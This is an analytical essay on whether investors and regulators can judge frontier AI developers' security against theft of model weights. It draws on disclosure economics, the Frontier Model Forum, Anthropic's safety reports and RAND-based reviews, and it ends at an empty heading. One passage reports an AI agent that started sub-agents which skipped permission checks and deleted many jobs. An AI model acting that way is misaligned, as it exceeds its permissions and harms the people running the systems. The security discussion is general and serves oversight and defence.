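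Herley's standard of proof may also be too strict. In *Practicing a Science of Security*, Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) object to judging security research by whether its claims can be falsified. They were answering a later paper by Herley and Paul van Oorschot, but their objection applies here too. Security researchers can learn from case studies and natural experiments, much as meteorologists learn from hurricanes without being able to cause them. This answers the charge that nobody can learn anything about security, but learning this way requires cases to study, and publicly known thefts of frontier weights are very rare.

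### What security chiefs know about their own defences

Grigg found some evidence for his view in a survey. Forrester's *The Value Of Corporate Secrets* (2010) reports the answers of 305 people in charge of security budgets at companies with more than 5,000 employees in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. They rated each of their security measures from 0 (bought but unused) to 3 (very effective), and counted their security incidents over the previous two years.

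Forrester found that the quarter of companies with the most valuable information averaged 59.5 incidents, while the quarter with the least valuable averaged 14.4. Yet the two groups rated their defences almost identically, at 2.5 and 2.6. The ratings stayed within that range when Forrester grouped the companies by security spending or by number of incidents. Forrester concluded that most companies don't know whether their security programmes work.

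The data don't support so strong a conclusion. The companies with valuable information were also more exposed, with an average of 168 outside partners against 104, so they could have had more incidents even with equally good defences. Many of the incidents were also minor. Nearly half of the roughly 40 incidents at the average company were lost phones and laptops, and losing a laptop doesn't mean that the encryption protecting its data failed. The companies reported all the figures themselves, and the figures leave out any break-in that a company never noticed.

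Microsoft and the security company RSA paid for the survey. Forrester's recommendations included software that stops data leaking out of a company, which Microsoft's press release, *New Independent Study Reveals Enterprises Are Under-Investing* (2010), lists among RSA's products. Newer surveys have the same weakness. Vumetric's *CISOs struggling to understand value of security controls data* (2023) reports that 95% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their defences worked all the time, while 79% had been surprised by an incident that got past those defences. Panaseer, the company quoted on the results, promotes continuous monitoring of security measures as the solution.

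On his blog, Financial Cryptography, Grigg admitted that the Forrester survey couldn't show whether he or Anderson was right, because it covered only buyers of security products, and both men already thought buyers were ignorant. He suggested surveying sellers too, and checking whether their claims matched their customers' incident rates.

For frontier developers, though, the survey is more relevant than Grigg allowed. A developer buys security products, but to its investors and customers it is in effect the seller of security. If security chiefs at large companies can't judge their own defences, then the seller is uninformed as well. The survey gives some support to that idea, but a company's poor knowledge of its lost laptops is only weak evidence of how well an AI developer understands its defences against a spy agency.

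### Measuring defences against a state

A developer would probably find its security against state attackers especially hard to measure, because it knows of few attempts, perhaps none. Grigg contrasts Visa, which suffers millions of frauds a year and remains solid, with Barings, a British bank that looked secure until a single disaster destroyed it. Visa can see within weeks whether a new measure reduces fraud. A developer guarding its weights is more like Barings, since it has too few known attacks to tell whether a new measure works.

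Pooling data from the whole industry would hardly help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five of ten frontier developers adopt a new security measure, and that it cuts each adopter's yearly chance of having its model weights stolen from 10% to 5%. By the usual statistical standards, showing that the measure works would take about 435 company-years of data from the adopters and as many from the other five. Collecting that much data would take 87 years, even if every theft were detected.

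State attackers also adapt. If a developer sees fewer malicious emails after training its staff, the attackers may have given up or started bribing a technician instead. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, which helped write RAND's 2024 report, the report estimates how feasible each of 38 routes to the weights is for different kinds of attacker. A developer can use those estimates to find neglected routes, but they are expert judgements, and a state will look for one that is wrong.

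Some flaws are also in other companies' software, where the developer has no way of knowing about them. In December 2019 Citrix, whose software lets employees work remotely, announced a serious flaw and published temporary protections. A month later, Dekker recalls, the Dutch cyber security centre advised organisations to switch the software off. A company that had followed all of Citrix's advice would have believed it was safe when it wasn't. Hackers who find such flaws first may sell them without telling the software's maker, so a well-funded attacker can have several that the defender has never heard of.

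### What developers know and outsiders do not

So a developer probably can't say how likely it is that a leading state could steal its weights, but it still knows more about its security than its investors do. It knows how many people work on security, how many security posts are vacant, which teams have exceptions to the access rules, and which problems its engineers reported months ago that nobody has fixed. Dekker says that a large organisation can have hundreds of thousands of known software weaknesses waiting for repair, a backlog that its security team can look up but an investor can't.

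Public statements give outsiders very little of this information. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, said that the company put more security resources into protecting the weights than into anything else. He could presumably also have said how many people worked on this and what work remained.

Internal tests widen the gap further. By Herley's own argument, nobody can prove that a system is secure, but a hired team that gets hold of the weights proves that it isn't. Suppose, for illustration, that such a team would succeed against 30% of weak developers and 2% of strong ones, and that everyone initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be weak or strong. If the team succeeds, the developer should put its chance of being strong at 6%. If the team fails, that chance rises only to 58%, because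 the team is much less capable than a state. Outsiders who never hear the result stay at 50%. Developers can therefore get very good evidence that they are weak, even though they can't get good evidence that they are strong.

Grigg concedes in his notes that sellers appear to have an advantage because they know what their product does, and that the distinction between his market and Akerlof's may not hold. But he replies that a seller needs to know only enough to make the sale. If so, some of the ignorance is a choice, because a developer that could find out how weak its security is may decide not to if it would gain nothing from knowing.

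A law can't make a company disclose what it doesn't know. Developers could publish or report their staffing, exceptions and unfixed problems straight away, and outsiders would learn something from them. But a developer that has never tested whether a skilled team could steal its weights has no test results to disclose. Ordering developers to disclose results might also discourage testing, since Grigg warns that managers who expect punishment for bad news will hide it. Testing therefore has to come first, and the law probably has to require it. European law already requires financial companies to let hired hackers attack them in realistic tests. Dekker, whose own bank has to comply, welcomes the rule because the tests find weaknesses before criminals do.

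## The argument that outsiders can learn enough, and that some secrecy is needed

The third view is that most outsiders need to know little about a developer's security. An investor choosing between two developers needs only some idea of which is better protected, not the exact probability that a state will steal their weights. A regulator may only need to know whether a developer has reached a minimum standard. People who hold this view accept that developers know more about their own security than outsiders do, but they expect outsiders to learn much of it, because a developer with good security gains when people recognise it. They also think developers should keep some details secret, since a foreign intelligence service can read anything that investors can.

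### Why silence should give weak firms away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave the theory behind the view that outsiders can learn enough in separate papers in 1981. They predicted that all but the worst firms will disclose their quality, because buyers take silence as a bad sign. Economists call this unraveling.

Suppose there are five developers, one at each of RAND's security levels. Each knows its own level and can prove it at no cost. Outsiders know there is one developer at each level, but not which is which. The example treats the levels as evenly spaced numbers, which RAND never claimed they were. If no developer discloses its level, outsiders assume each is at the average, which is 3. The developers at SL4 and SL5 are above that average, so they disclose. Outsiders can then work out that the remaining three average only 2, so the developer at SL3, which had nothing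 to gain from disclosing before, now has a reason to disclose too.

| Developers still silent | Their average level | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 to SL5 | 3 | SL4 and SL5 |
| SL1 to SL3 | 2 | SL3 |
| SL1 and SL2 | 1.5 | SL2 |
| SL1 | 1 | Nobody |

Buyers in Akerlof's used-car market have the same ignorance, but that market collapses because the owner of a good car can't prove that it is good. These developers can prove their level, so it matters a lot whether real developers could too.

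So far, unraveling hasn't happened in frontier AI. The 2026 estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic reached the public through a Financial Times report. Some developers do volunteer unflattering facts, as Anthropic did when it admitted limits to its protection against state attackers. The theory predicts that a developer in the middle of the scale will make such admissions to distinguish itself from those at the bottom. But an admission of weakness doesn't prove how strong the rest of the defences are.

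### Where the prediction fails

Unraveling requires that firms know how secure they are, that they can prove it easily, and that their audience treats silence as a sign of poor security. Frontier AI doesn't fully meet any of these conditions.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. In his model, investors can't be sure that a manager has any information to disclose. As Schaefer (2022) explains in a later extension, a manager with no information can't credibly prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore keep quiet and pass for one with no news.

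Suppose there are now ten developers, two at each level from SL1 to SL5. One of each pair has tested its defences and can prove its level. The other has never tested them, so it has to stay silent. The five untested developers have an average level of 3. The tested developers at SL3, SL4 and SL5 disclose their levels, which leaves seven silent developers with an average of about 2.6. Disclosing would lower the reputations of the tested developers at SL1 and SL2, so they stay silent too. If tested and untested developers are both spread evenly across the levels, a developer that knows it is at SL2 can hide whenever more than one developer in six is untested.

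Untested developers in the example also have a reason to test. If they can hide bad results, testing raises the level they can expect outsiders to assign them from 2.6 to about 3.4. If testing were cheap and reliable, every developer would do it, none could plausibly claim not to know how secure it was, and unraveling would resume. But passing a test is only weak evidence of security against a state attacker. Leaks don't solve the problem either. Schaefer finds that they make bad news harder to hide, but that investors also think better of a company when nothing has leaked, which gives its managers more reason to keep quiet.

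Proving a security level is the hardest condition to meet. RAND's lists of measures aren't a compliance standard, and a proof that was valid in March may be out of date by June if the company has relaxed its access rules. Disclosure also takes staff time and may help attackers. In the five-developer example, if these drawbacks are equivalent to losing 0.7 of a level, the SL2 developer stays silent, because it would end up with 1.3 if it disclosed and 1.5 if it didn't. If they are equivalent to losing 1.2 levels, the SL3 developer stays silent too.

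*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which one player had private information and could choose whether to reveal it to another. Players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence. How much players withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average those expectations were accurate. If outsiders always assumed that a silent developer was at SL3, developers at SL1 and SL2 would never have a reason to disclose their level.

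Jin and colleagues found this leniency when players didn't get repeated feedback. People judging frontier developers also lack feedback, because they seldom learn whether a silent company had weak security. Professional investors may be harder to fool than players in a laboratory, but they don't get much feedback either. An article on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, concluded that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. A regulator could do this by publishing a list of basic security questions and naming the developers that declined to answer them.

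### Could a weak developer offer a warranty?

A developer that can't prove how secure it is may still be able to signal it by doing something that only a developer with strong security would find worthwhile. Economists call this a separating signal. If a developer with weak security would also gain from doing it, outsiders learn nothing from it.

Grossman's 1981 paper also dealt with warranties. A developer could promise to pay its customers or investors a large sum if anyone stole its weights. In the earlier invented example, a strong developer has a 2% chance of losing its weights in a given year and a weak one has a 30% chance. A promise to pay $1 billion would cost the strong developer an average of $20 million a year and the weak one $300 million. If the promise brought in $100 million of extra business a year, only the strong developer would make it. The promise would also discourage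 the strong developer from letting its defences slip, because weaker defences would immediately raise its expected payout.

These figures assume that every theft becomes public. If only one in ten does, the expected costs fall to $2 million and $30 million, and both developers profit from making the promise. Raising the payout to $10 billion would again make the promise profitable only for the strong developer, but customers would have to believe that a company could find $10 billion just after losing its main asset. A warranty also gives a developer a reason not to look for intruders, since the developer only pays for thefts that come to light. And a weak developer that wrongly thought it was strong would still make the promise.

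### Bug bounties

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report security flaws. It should cost a developer with weak security more than one with strong security, because there are more flaws to find. But the amounts are small enough that either would pay them for a reputation for openness. If outsiders can find 200 flaws at the weak developer and 20 at the strong one, and each flaw earns its finder $5,000 (all invented numbers), the weak developer pays $1 million and the strong one $100,000. The developer also decides which systems the bounty covers, and it can leave out the ones that hold the model weights. Ordinary bounties also don't invite outsiders to test security by bribing a technician or breaking into a data centre.

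A more informative offer would be a large prize for copying a dummy file that the developer protects exactly as it protects the weights. A developer with weak security would hesitate to make the same offer, because it might have to pay. But even a $10 million prize would mostly test defences against criminals. RAND puts the cost of an SL3 operation at up to $1 million, so a team spending that much would profit on average if its chance of success were above 10%. An SL4 operation can cost $10 million, as much as the prize, and a state that got in would rather have the real weights than the money. If nobody claimed the prize for several years, outsiders could be more confident that the developer had reached SL3, but they would learn little about whether it had reached SL4 or SL5.

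### Hiring former spies

In November 2026 several news outlets reported that AI companies were hiring from intelligence agencies. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had by then hired 33 people for counterintelligence work that year, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, and that OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine. Reuters compiled the numbers from workforce data tracked by Revelio Labs.

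A weak developer could afford these hires. Most of the salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000, so 33 recruits would cost roughly $7 million to $17 million a year, less than 2% of the cost of a $1 billion training run. But money may not be the main obstacle. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a risk-management firm, told Reuters that demand for experienced people exceeded supply. Former intelligence officers also see a company's defences from the inside, and those with a reputation to protect might refuse to work for a company that ignored their advice. That would make the hires harder for a weak developer to copy. However, outsiders who see the appointments rarely hear about the refusals, and a count of hires doesn't show how many people stayed.

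A company may also hire counterintelligence staff because it has discovered a problem.

AI companies may have hired some of the recruits to win business. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) connects the rush for former intelligence staff with contracts from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which could be a lifeline for AI companies if their market valuations fall. A CIA veteran's experience may help a company both catch spies and sell to the CIA.

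Outsiders can probably learn more from the type of job than from the number of hires. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring its own staff. That work directly addresses the risk that a state will bribe or coerce an employee. Anthropic also has a national security advisory council, whose members include a former senator and a former deputy director of the CIA, and OpenAI has a former head of the National Security Agency on its board. A developer with weak security could copy these appointments more easily, because a prominent person can join as an adviser without checking who has access to the weights.

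Hiring is therefore weak evidence of good security, and ordinary bounties are weaker still. A warranty would be better evidence if thefts reliably came to light, but outsiders could then mostly judge a developer's security without one.

### Which details would help a thief

The optimistic view also holds that outsiders shouldn't be able to see everything. An attacker who knows what triggers an alarm can avoid triggering it, and one who knows which employees can access the weights knows whom to bribe.

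But secrecy is more useful for some facts about a company's defences than for others. A reasonable test is whether knowing the fact would save an attacker much work. On most subjects, a developer could publish a general description and keep the details secret.

| Subject | What outsiders could be told | What an attacker could use |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | How many people have it | Who they are |
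| Copies of the weights | Whether every copy has the same protection | Where each copy is |
| Outside tests | When the last one took place, what it covered and whether it succeeded | The route the testers took, until the developer closes it |
| Known flaws | How many are overdue for repair | Which systems have them |
| Monitoring | Whether someone is on duty at night | What sets off an alarm |

The division isn't perfect. Knowing which developer has the most overdue repairs would help investors, but it would also help a state decide which developer to attack. Publishing this might still be worth the risk, because it would push the developer to do the repairs, and a capable state may find out anyway. Some physical measures are hardly secret. Constantin's article mentions "tented spaces" at OpenAI's offices, turnstiles there that a spy would notice on a first visit, and a building at Meta that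 even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter.

Cryptographers have a stricter rule, which the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. A cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A developer can follow this rule for its encryption, but not for its whole defence. Engineers can replace a leaked key in minutes, but a developer can't quickly replace its buildings, staff or network layout. Keeping details of these secret slows attackers down, though perhaps not by much for those at the top of RAND's scale.

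### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

Developers already share some sensitive information without publishing it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Its director told a US congressional subcommittee that Amazon and Meta were also members, and that all six members had joined its information-sharing agreement (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

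The members signed the agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that it is voluntary and lets members share information about flaws in their models, such as ways to get round safeguards; dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon; and threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Information about threats matters most for weight theft, because a developer that catches an intruder can tell its competitors who was behind the attempt and how it worked.

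The Frontier Model Forum's first-year progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, lists security vulnerabilities, collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and improved safety protocols among the information members have shared. Members can also use the exchange to address current problems. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation of their models.

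Members may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to improve their threat detection or repair weaknesses in their own systems. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says the exchange is kept confidential because companies will share less if they fear penalties from regulators, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. This is plausible, since a security chief is more likely to describe a near miss to a few counterparts who have had near misses themselves than to a group that includes the company's investors.

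The agreement excludes non-member developers, including xAI, which makes Grok, and the Chinese companies, as well as governments, investors, customers and the public. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies and is exploring how to share with governments. Meserole said that many developers already had separate voluntary channels to the US government. He asked for clearer guidance on what competition law allows companies to share and when information they volunteer to an agency might become public. In its workshop slides of the same title (2026), the Forum adds that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting and warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties.

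Membership of the Frontier Model Forum doesn't show that a company protects its model weights well. The Forum's *Membership* requires members to show that they can build or deploy frontier models, publish guidelines for managing the risks, support safety research and fund the Forum for at least three years, but it sets no minimum level of protection for weights. Outsiders also can't easily judge how well the exchange works. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found the details of the exchange's implementation and use unclear. The Forum has since said that the exchange led to concrete security improvements, but it hasn't said how many or given an example involving the theft of weights.

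### Secrecy also protects weak developers

Critics object that a developer with poor security can give the same reason for its silence as one with good security. Unraveling works only if a silent developer has no good excuse. If all five developers in the earlier example decline to speak on security grounds, and outsiders accept this, outsiders will keep rating all of them at 3. They will then overrate the developer at SL1 by two levels and underrate the one at SL5 by the same amount.

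The two parts of the optimistic view therefore conflict, because the stronger the case for secrecy, the less outsiders can conclude from a developer's silence. The conflict is smaller if outsiders accept security as a reason for silence only about the specific facts in the right-hand column of the table above. A developer that won't say where it keeps its weights may be acting responsibly, but one that won't say when its defences were last tested probably has a reason other than security.

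One compromise is to show the sensitive details only to a few trusted people. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that developers should share information about risks with other developers and with governments, and that independent experts should help both groups understand it. Reports of failures are especially useful because they show where safeguards break down, which helps other developers revise their own safety policies. After a confidential audit, the trusted group could also publish a short verdict for investors and the public, such as that a company had met the requirements for SL3 on a certain date. This would give developers with strong security something to disclose and stop those with weak security from using the need for secrecy as a reason to disclose nothing.

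If only a few trusted people can see confidential security details, it matters a lot who chooses them. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to set up a safety standards body without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027. The companies know more about frontier AI than almost anyone else, but they would be helping to write the standards that apply to them. Government reviewers would be more independent, but they might lack the expertise, and companies might tell them less.

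The trusted group also has to stay small. A state could bribe or hack anyone who sees the details, and an office that held a list of every developer's weaknesses would be a more attractive target than any one developer. Everyone outside the group has to rely on what its members are willing to say in public. The Forum's members can warn each other about an attack, but they don't publish assessments of each other's defences, so these warnings don't help an investor compare two of them.

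## What developers' public security claims reveal

Investors and customers never see the warnings that members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange, so they mostly depend on what each developer publishes. Developers now publish a lot about security, and a careful reader can often work out which attackers a company isn't trying to stop. It is much harder to tell whether the company would stop the others.

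### How five companies describe their security

For a security claim to be useful, the company has to name an attacker, say how well it can resist that attacker, list its controls (individual security measures) and give some evidence that they work. If a company promises "strong protection" without naming an attacker, a theft could not prove the promise wrong.

Anthropic comes closest to supplying all four. The other large US developers set out their positions in safety frameworks published in 2025. xAI made the boldest claim, that its security was good enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. Google DeepMind used RAND's scale to recommend levels for the whole industry, SL2 for some dangerous capabilities and SL4 for a model that could automate AI research, but did not give the level Google had reached. OpenAI set its own "High" standard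 and promised to stop developing any model that reached its "Critical" threshold until it had specified stricter controls. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, which lets Meta decide how much protection is too expensive.

| Developer | Attacker named | Level claimed | Controls listed | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
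| Anthropic (2025 and 2026) | Criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, with targeted state attacks excluded | "Highly protected" against most attackers | Many, some with redacted caveats | Certificates, a staffing figure, audits without results, accounts of incidents |
| OpenAI (2025) | No single type | Its own "High" standard | Yes, in general terms | Mentions independent audits |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Implied by RAND's levels | Recommends SL2 to SL4 | Few | None on the level reached |
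| Meta (2025) | Hackers in general | None | Restricted access to the most dangerous models | None |
| xAI (2025) | Motivated non-state attackers | Enough to stop them | Few | None |

xAI and Anthropic make roughly the same claim, that they can keep out criminals but not necessarily states. Of the two, only Anthropic has published enough for outsiders to find gaps in its claim.

### Anthropic's report of May 2025

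Anthropic grades its own protections by AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3 is different from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It hadn't established that the model needed the extra protection. The security half of the standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

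Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mentions more than 100 new controls and describes some of them. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Staff computers run only approved software. Changes to sensitive code need extra review.

The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. To illustrate with invented numbers, an intruder copying two terabytes of weights would need a little over two days at 10 megabytes a second, but more than seven months at 100 kilobytes a second. The slower speed gives the company much longer to notice. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and said it expected them to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they weren't low enough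 in May 2025. Outsiders would need to know the actual speeds to judge how far off the limits were, but publishing them could also help a thief.

Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or "security-adjacent" roles, near the bottom of the 5% to 10% range it had said ASL-3 would need. It held four certificates, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, which many ordinary software companies also hold. Outside auditors had examined an early design of the ASL-3 controls and made what Anthropic called important suggestions, but Anthropic didn't name the auditors or publish their findings. It also hired people to attack its systems but didn't publish the results, which would be better evidence of security than the certificates.

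The most revealing passage may be Anthropic's list of unfinished work, which included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Every large company has such exceptions, and Anthropic deserves credit for mentioning them. But an outsider can't tell whether there were five or 500, or whether any affected the weights.

### Insiders and the change to the standard

Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 covers in May 2025, the same month it first applied the standard. Its public history of the policy describes a minor revision to a footnote on 14 May (Anthropic, 2026). The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the revision extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

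Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider by access, though most readers would take the term to mean a skilled insider, perhaps a trained spy. A "basic" insider has no access, even temporary, to systems that process the weights. A "sophisticated" insider has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access, so a researcher who can ask for access qualifies even if she knows nothing about hacking. The ASL-3 standard therefore leaves out the employees best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic has controls that would hinder them, such as requiring a second person's approval, but it can meet ASL-3 without being highly protected against them.

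RAND's SL3, by contrast, covers insiders as well as criminal gangs and industrial spies, so a company could meet every requirement of ASL-3 and still fall a little short of SL3. Anyone could have worked this out in 2025 by comparing the two definitions, without inside information from Anthropic.

The public record fits two explanations. Anthropic may have been unable to meet its own standard and lowered it just in time, or it may have realised that its wording promised too much and corrected it in public before relying on it. Either way, an investor who checked only whether Anthropic had met ASL-3 would have got the answer "yes" without learning that the standard had changed.

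According to an older entry in the policy's history, Anthropic planned in October 2024 to remove "persistent, high-privilege access to model weights". Seven months later, its definition of a sophisticated insider still allowed for people with persistent access to systems that process the weights. An outsider can't tell whether these are different kinds of access or the plan was unfinished.

### The dispute over cloud partners' staff

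The new footnote led to a public argument on an online forum about who counts as an insider. Amazon, Google and other cloud companies run the data centres where Anthropic's models operate. A critic argued that some of these companies' managers and technicians could access the model weights, and that their employers' interests differ from Anthropic's. If Anthropic classed these people as sophisticated insiders, its security standard did not cover the threat they posed, and the policy did not make that clear to readers. The critic estimated that there might be hundreds of such people, or perhaps only tens.

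An Anthropic employee replied that, as he understood it, the standard did cover partners' staff who could touch the machines but weren't authorised to access the weights. He thought Anthropic was highly protected against them, but said that this wasn't his decision and that he didn't know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' security. The critic thought it unlikely that Anthropic was so well protected, but couldn't see how to take the argument further.

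They could not settle the dispute partly because the wording is ambiguous. A technician who can open a server but has no password for it might or might not have "access to systems that process model weights". Anthropic could clarify this in a sentence. The rest of the dispute depended on private facts: how many people at each partner have authorised access, what stops the others, and whether anyone has tested it. Anthropic says that partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against insider threats, but does not say how it checks. Even someone inside the company, arguing in good faith, could offer only an impression.

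Anthropic could have settled much of this without helping anyone steal the weights. It could have published how many people at its partners had authorised access to them, and when an outside team last tested the protections against people without that access.

### The Risk Report of August 2026

In 2026 Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports, which assess the dangers from all its models together. The second, published in August, runs to 186 pages and has an appendix on protecting the weights. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises that appendix. Anthropic aims its ASL-3 protections at cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders from their scope, as well as state attackers who use novel chains of "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers don't yet know about. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, including itself,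 could stop such attackers.

Anthropic was blunter in August 2026 than in 2025, admitting that it couldn't stop the best state attackers, whether or not it needed to. In 2025 it said that it had left out targeted state attacks because it expected further tests to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase a state's ability to do harm. That is harder to believe of its 2026 models, because ai.rud.is reports that pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5 found a meaningful leap in its ability to carry out cyberattacks, which a hostile state would value.

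Anthropic can't inspect OpenAI's or Google's systems, but its claim that no competitor does better is credible, because a competitor that could stop such attackers would have a strong reason to say so. None of the other four companies had done so in their 2025 frameworks.

Anthropic also expects the problem to get worse. Its models run in a growing number of data centres, some better protected than others. Attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences. As Anthropic checks its customers more closely and makes its models harder to distil, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. Outsiders therefore can't assume that a developer's weights have become safer because it has tightened its rules for customers.

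The appendix lists ten controls. Besides those from 2025, they include requiring users of powerful cloud accounts to log in again every hour and rejecting sensitive commands from unapproved locations. Anthropic redacted its caveats to six of the ten controls and didn't say which six.

This is probably a reasonable way to keep attackers uncertain, but it makes the list much less useful to everyone else. Suppose a reader cares most about the limits on outgoing data and the second person's approval. If the caveats are equally likely to apply to any of the controls, there is an 87% chance that at least one of these two has a hidden caveat. The caveat could be trivial, such as a few old laptops awaiting an update, or serious, such as a data centre where the control doesn't work yet.

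There is some reason to think Anthropic's redactions hide bad news. The evaluation group METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have publicly summarized the caveats instead of redacting them. It could have said, for example, that two of the six would matter to a criminal gang and that it expected to fix both by spring.

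### What the incidents add

The accounts of incidents are more informative than the list of controls. In one case, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked this, but its later review of AI activity still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive computers.

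The incident shows that in at least one sensitive place, Anthropic was monitoring less than a reader of its list of controls might assume. It doesn't show that a spy could have copied the weights unnoticed, because that system is for monitoring Anthropic's AI agents, not human intruders.

Another incident shows that an honest public claim can be wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk of its models helping someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the February risk to "low" after discovering that, for eleven months, contractors who rated its models' answers had been using the models without the filters that block dangerous biology. About 50,000 people had taken part in some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging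 of what they would have caught.

A later review found no evidence of concerning misuse, and nobody had accessed the weights. But Anthropic had published a sincere assessment of its own systems while they had a large gap, which it missed because it hadn't thought to look there. This fits Grigg's description of a seller who doesn't know how good the security is either. When a developer says it is well protected against criminals, it may be honestly mistaken or exaggerating.

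### The security reviews of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought that the companies' spending on cybersecurity did not match how they talk about risk, and that the government should require them to do more.

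Several outlets repeated the rating, but their articles all rest on the same newspaper report, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations. Reuters couldn't confirm that report. The articles also differ slightly on the rating. *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), on the Israeli news site ynet, puts the companies at level three (SL3) or slightly below it, while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below it. The difference matters because a company at SL3 should be able to stop a criminal gang, and one below it might not.

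The finding that neither company could reliably stop a capable state was unsurprising. Anthropic had said so itself four months earlier, and *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, had already estimated that frontier companies were at roughly SL3. The suggestion that the two companies may fall short even of SL3 is more worrying. Anthropic claims to be highly protected against criminals and corporate spies, and the public accounts don't give the reason for any shortfall. The reviews are consistent with Anthropic's claim if it missed SL3 only because of insiders with access to the weights, but the claim was wrong if the weakness was in its defences against criminals.

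Anthropic disputed how the newspaper had characterised the reviews, and said that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. This is a serious objection, but it doesn't show that the rating was too low. An outside reviewer may rate a company too harshly after missing a good control that it has kept secret, or too generously after missing hundreds of exceptions to a control that looks good on paper.

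If the objection is right, even RAND, which invented the scale and knows the subject as well as anyone, can't rate Anthropic reliably without seeing its systems. Investors and customers who read Anthropic's website certainly can't. In Faisal's account, Anthropic questioned the method in its reply but didn't offer another rating. The company could answer the reviews most convincingly by letting RAND or another independent group inspect its systems and publish a level.

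### What the scorecards measure

Some organisations score companies' public statements, which seems to make developers easy to compare. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards, including one to protect unreleased model weights. The average score for protecting weights was 17%. Eleven companies got zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

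Wang and colleagues graded only what companies had disclosed, so the scores do not show that 11 companies leave their weights unprotected. A company with excellent defences would score zero if it published nothing about them, and one with poor defences could score well by describing them at length. The researchers recommended that companies disclose how they are keeping their promises in ways that others can verify, which would bring scores closer to actual security.

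The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has the same limitation. A panel of experts grades companies using public information and their answers to a questionnaire. No company got more than a C+ in either 2025 edition. The index covers subjects such as risk assessment and information sharing, but it doesn't grade weight security separately. A company could therefore raise its overall grade by publishing a better safety framework without making its weights any safer.

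The scores have some use, since a zero means outsiders have no public evidence to judge by, and a low ranking may embarrass a company into publishing more. But a customer who used them to choose the developer least likely to have its weights stolen would mostly be choosing the one that writes the most about itself. If enough customers did that, developers would have a reason to put writing about security ahead of improving it, which is the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described.

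### Does candour pay?

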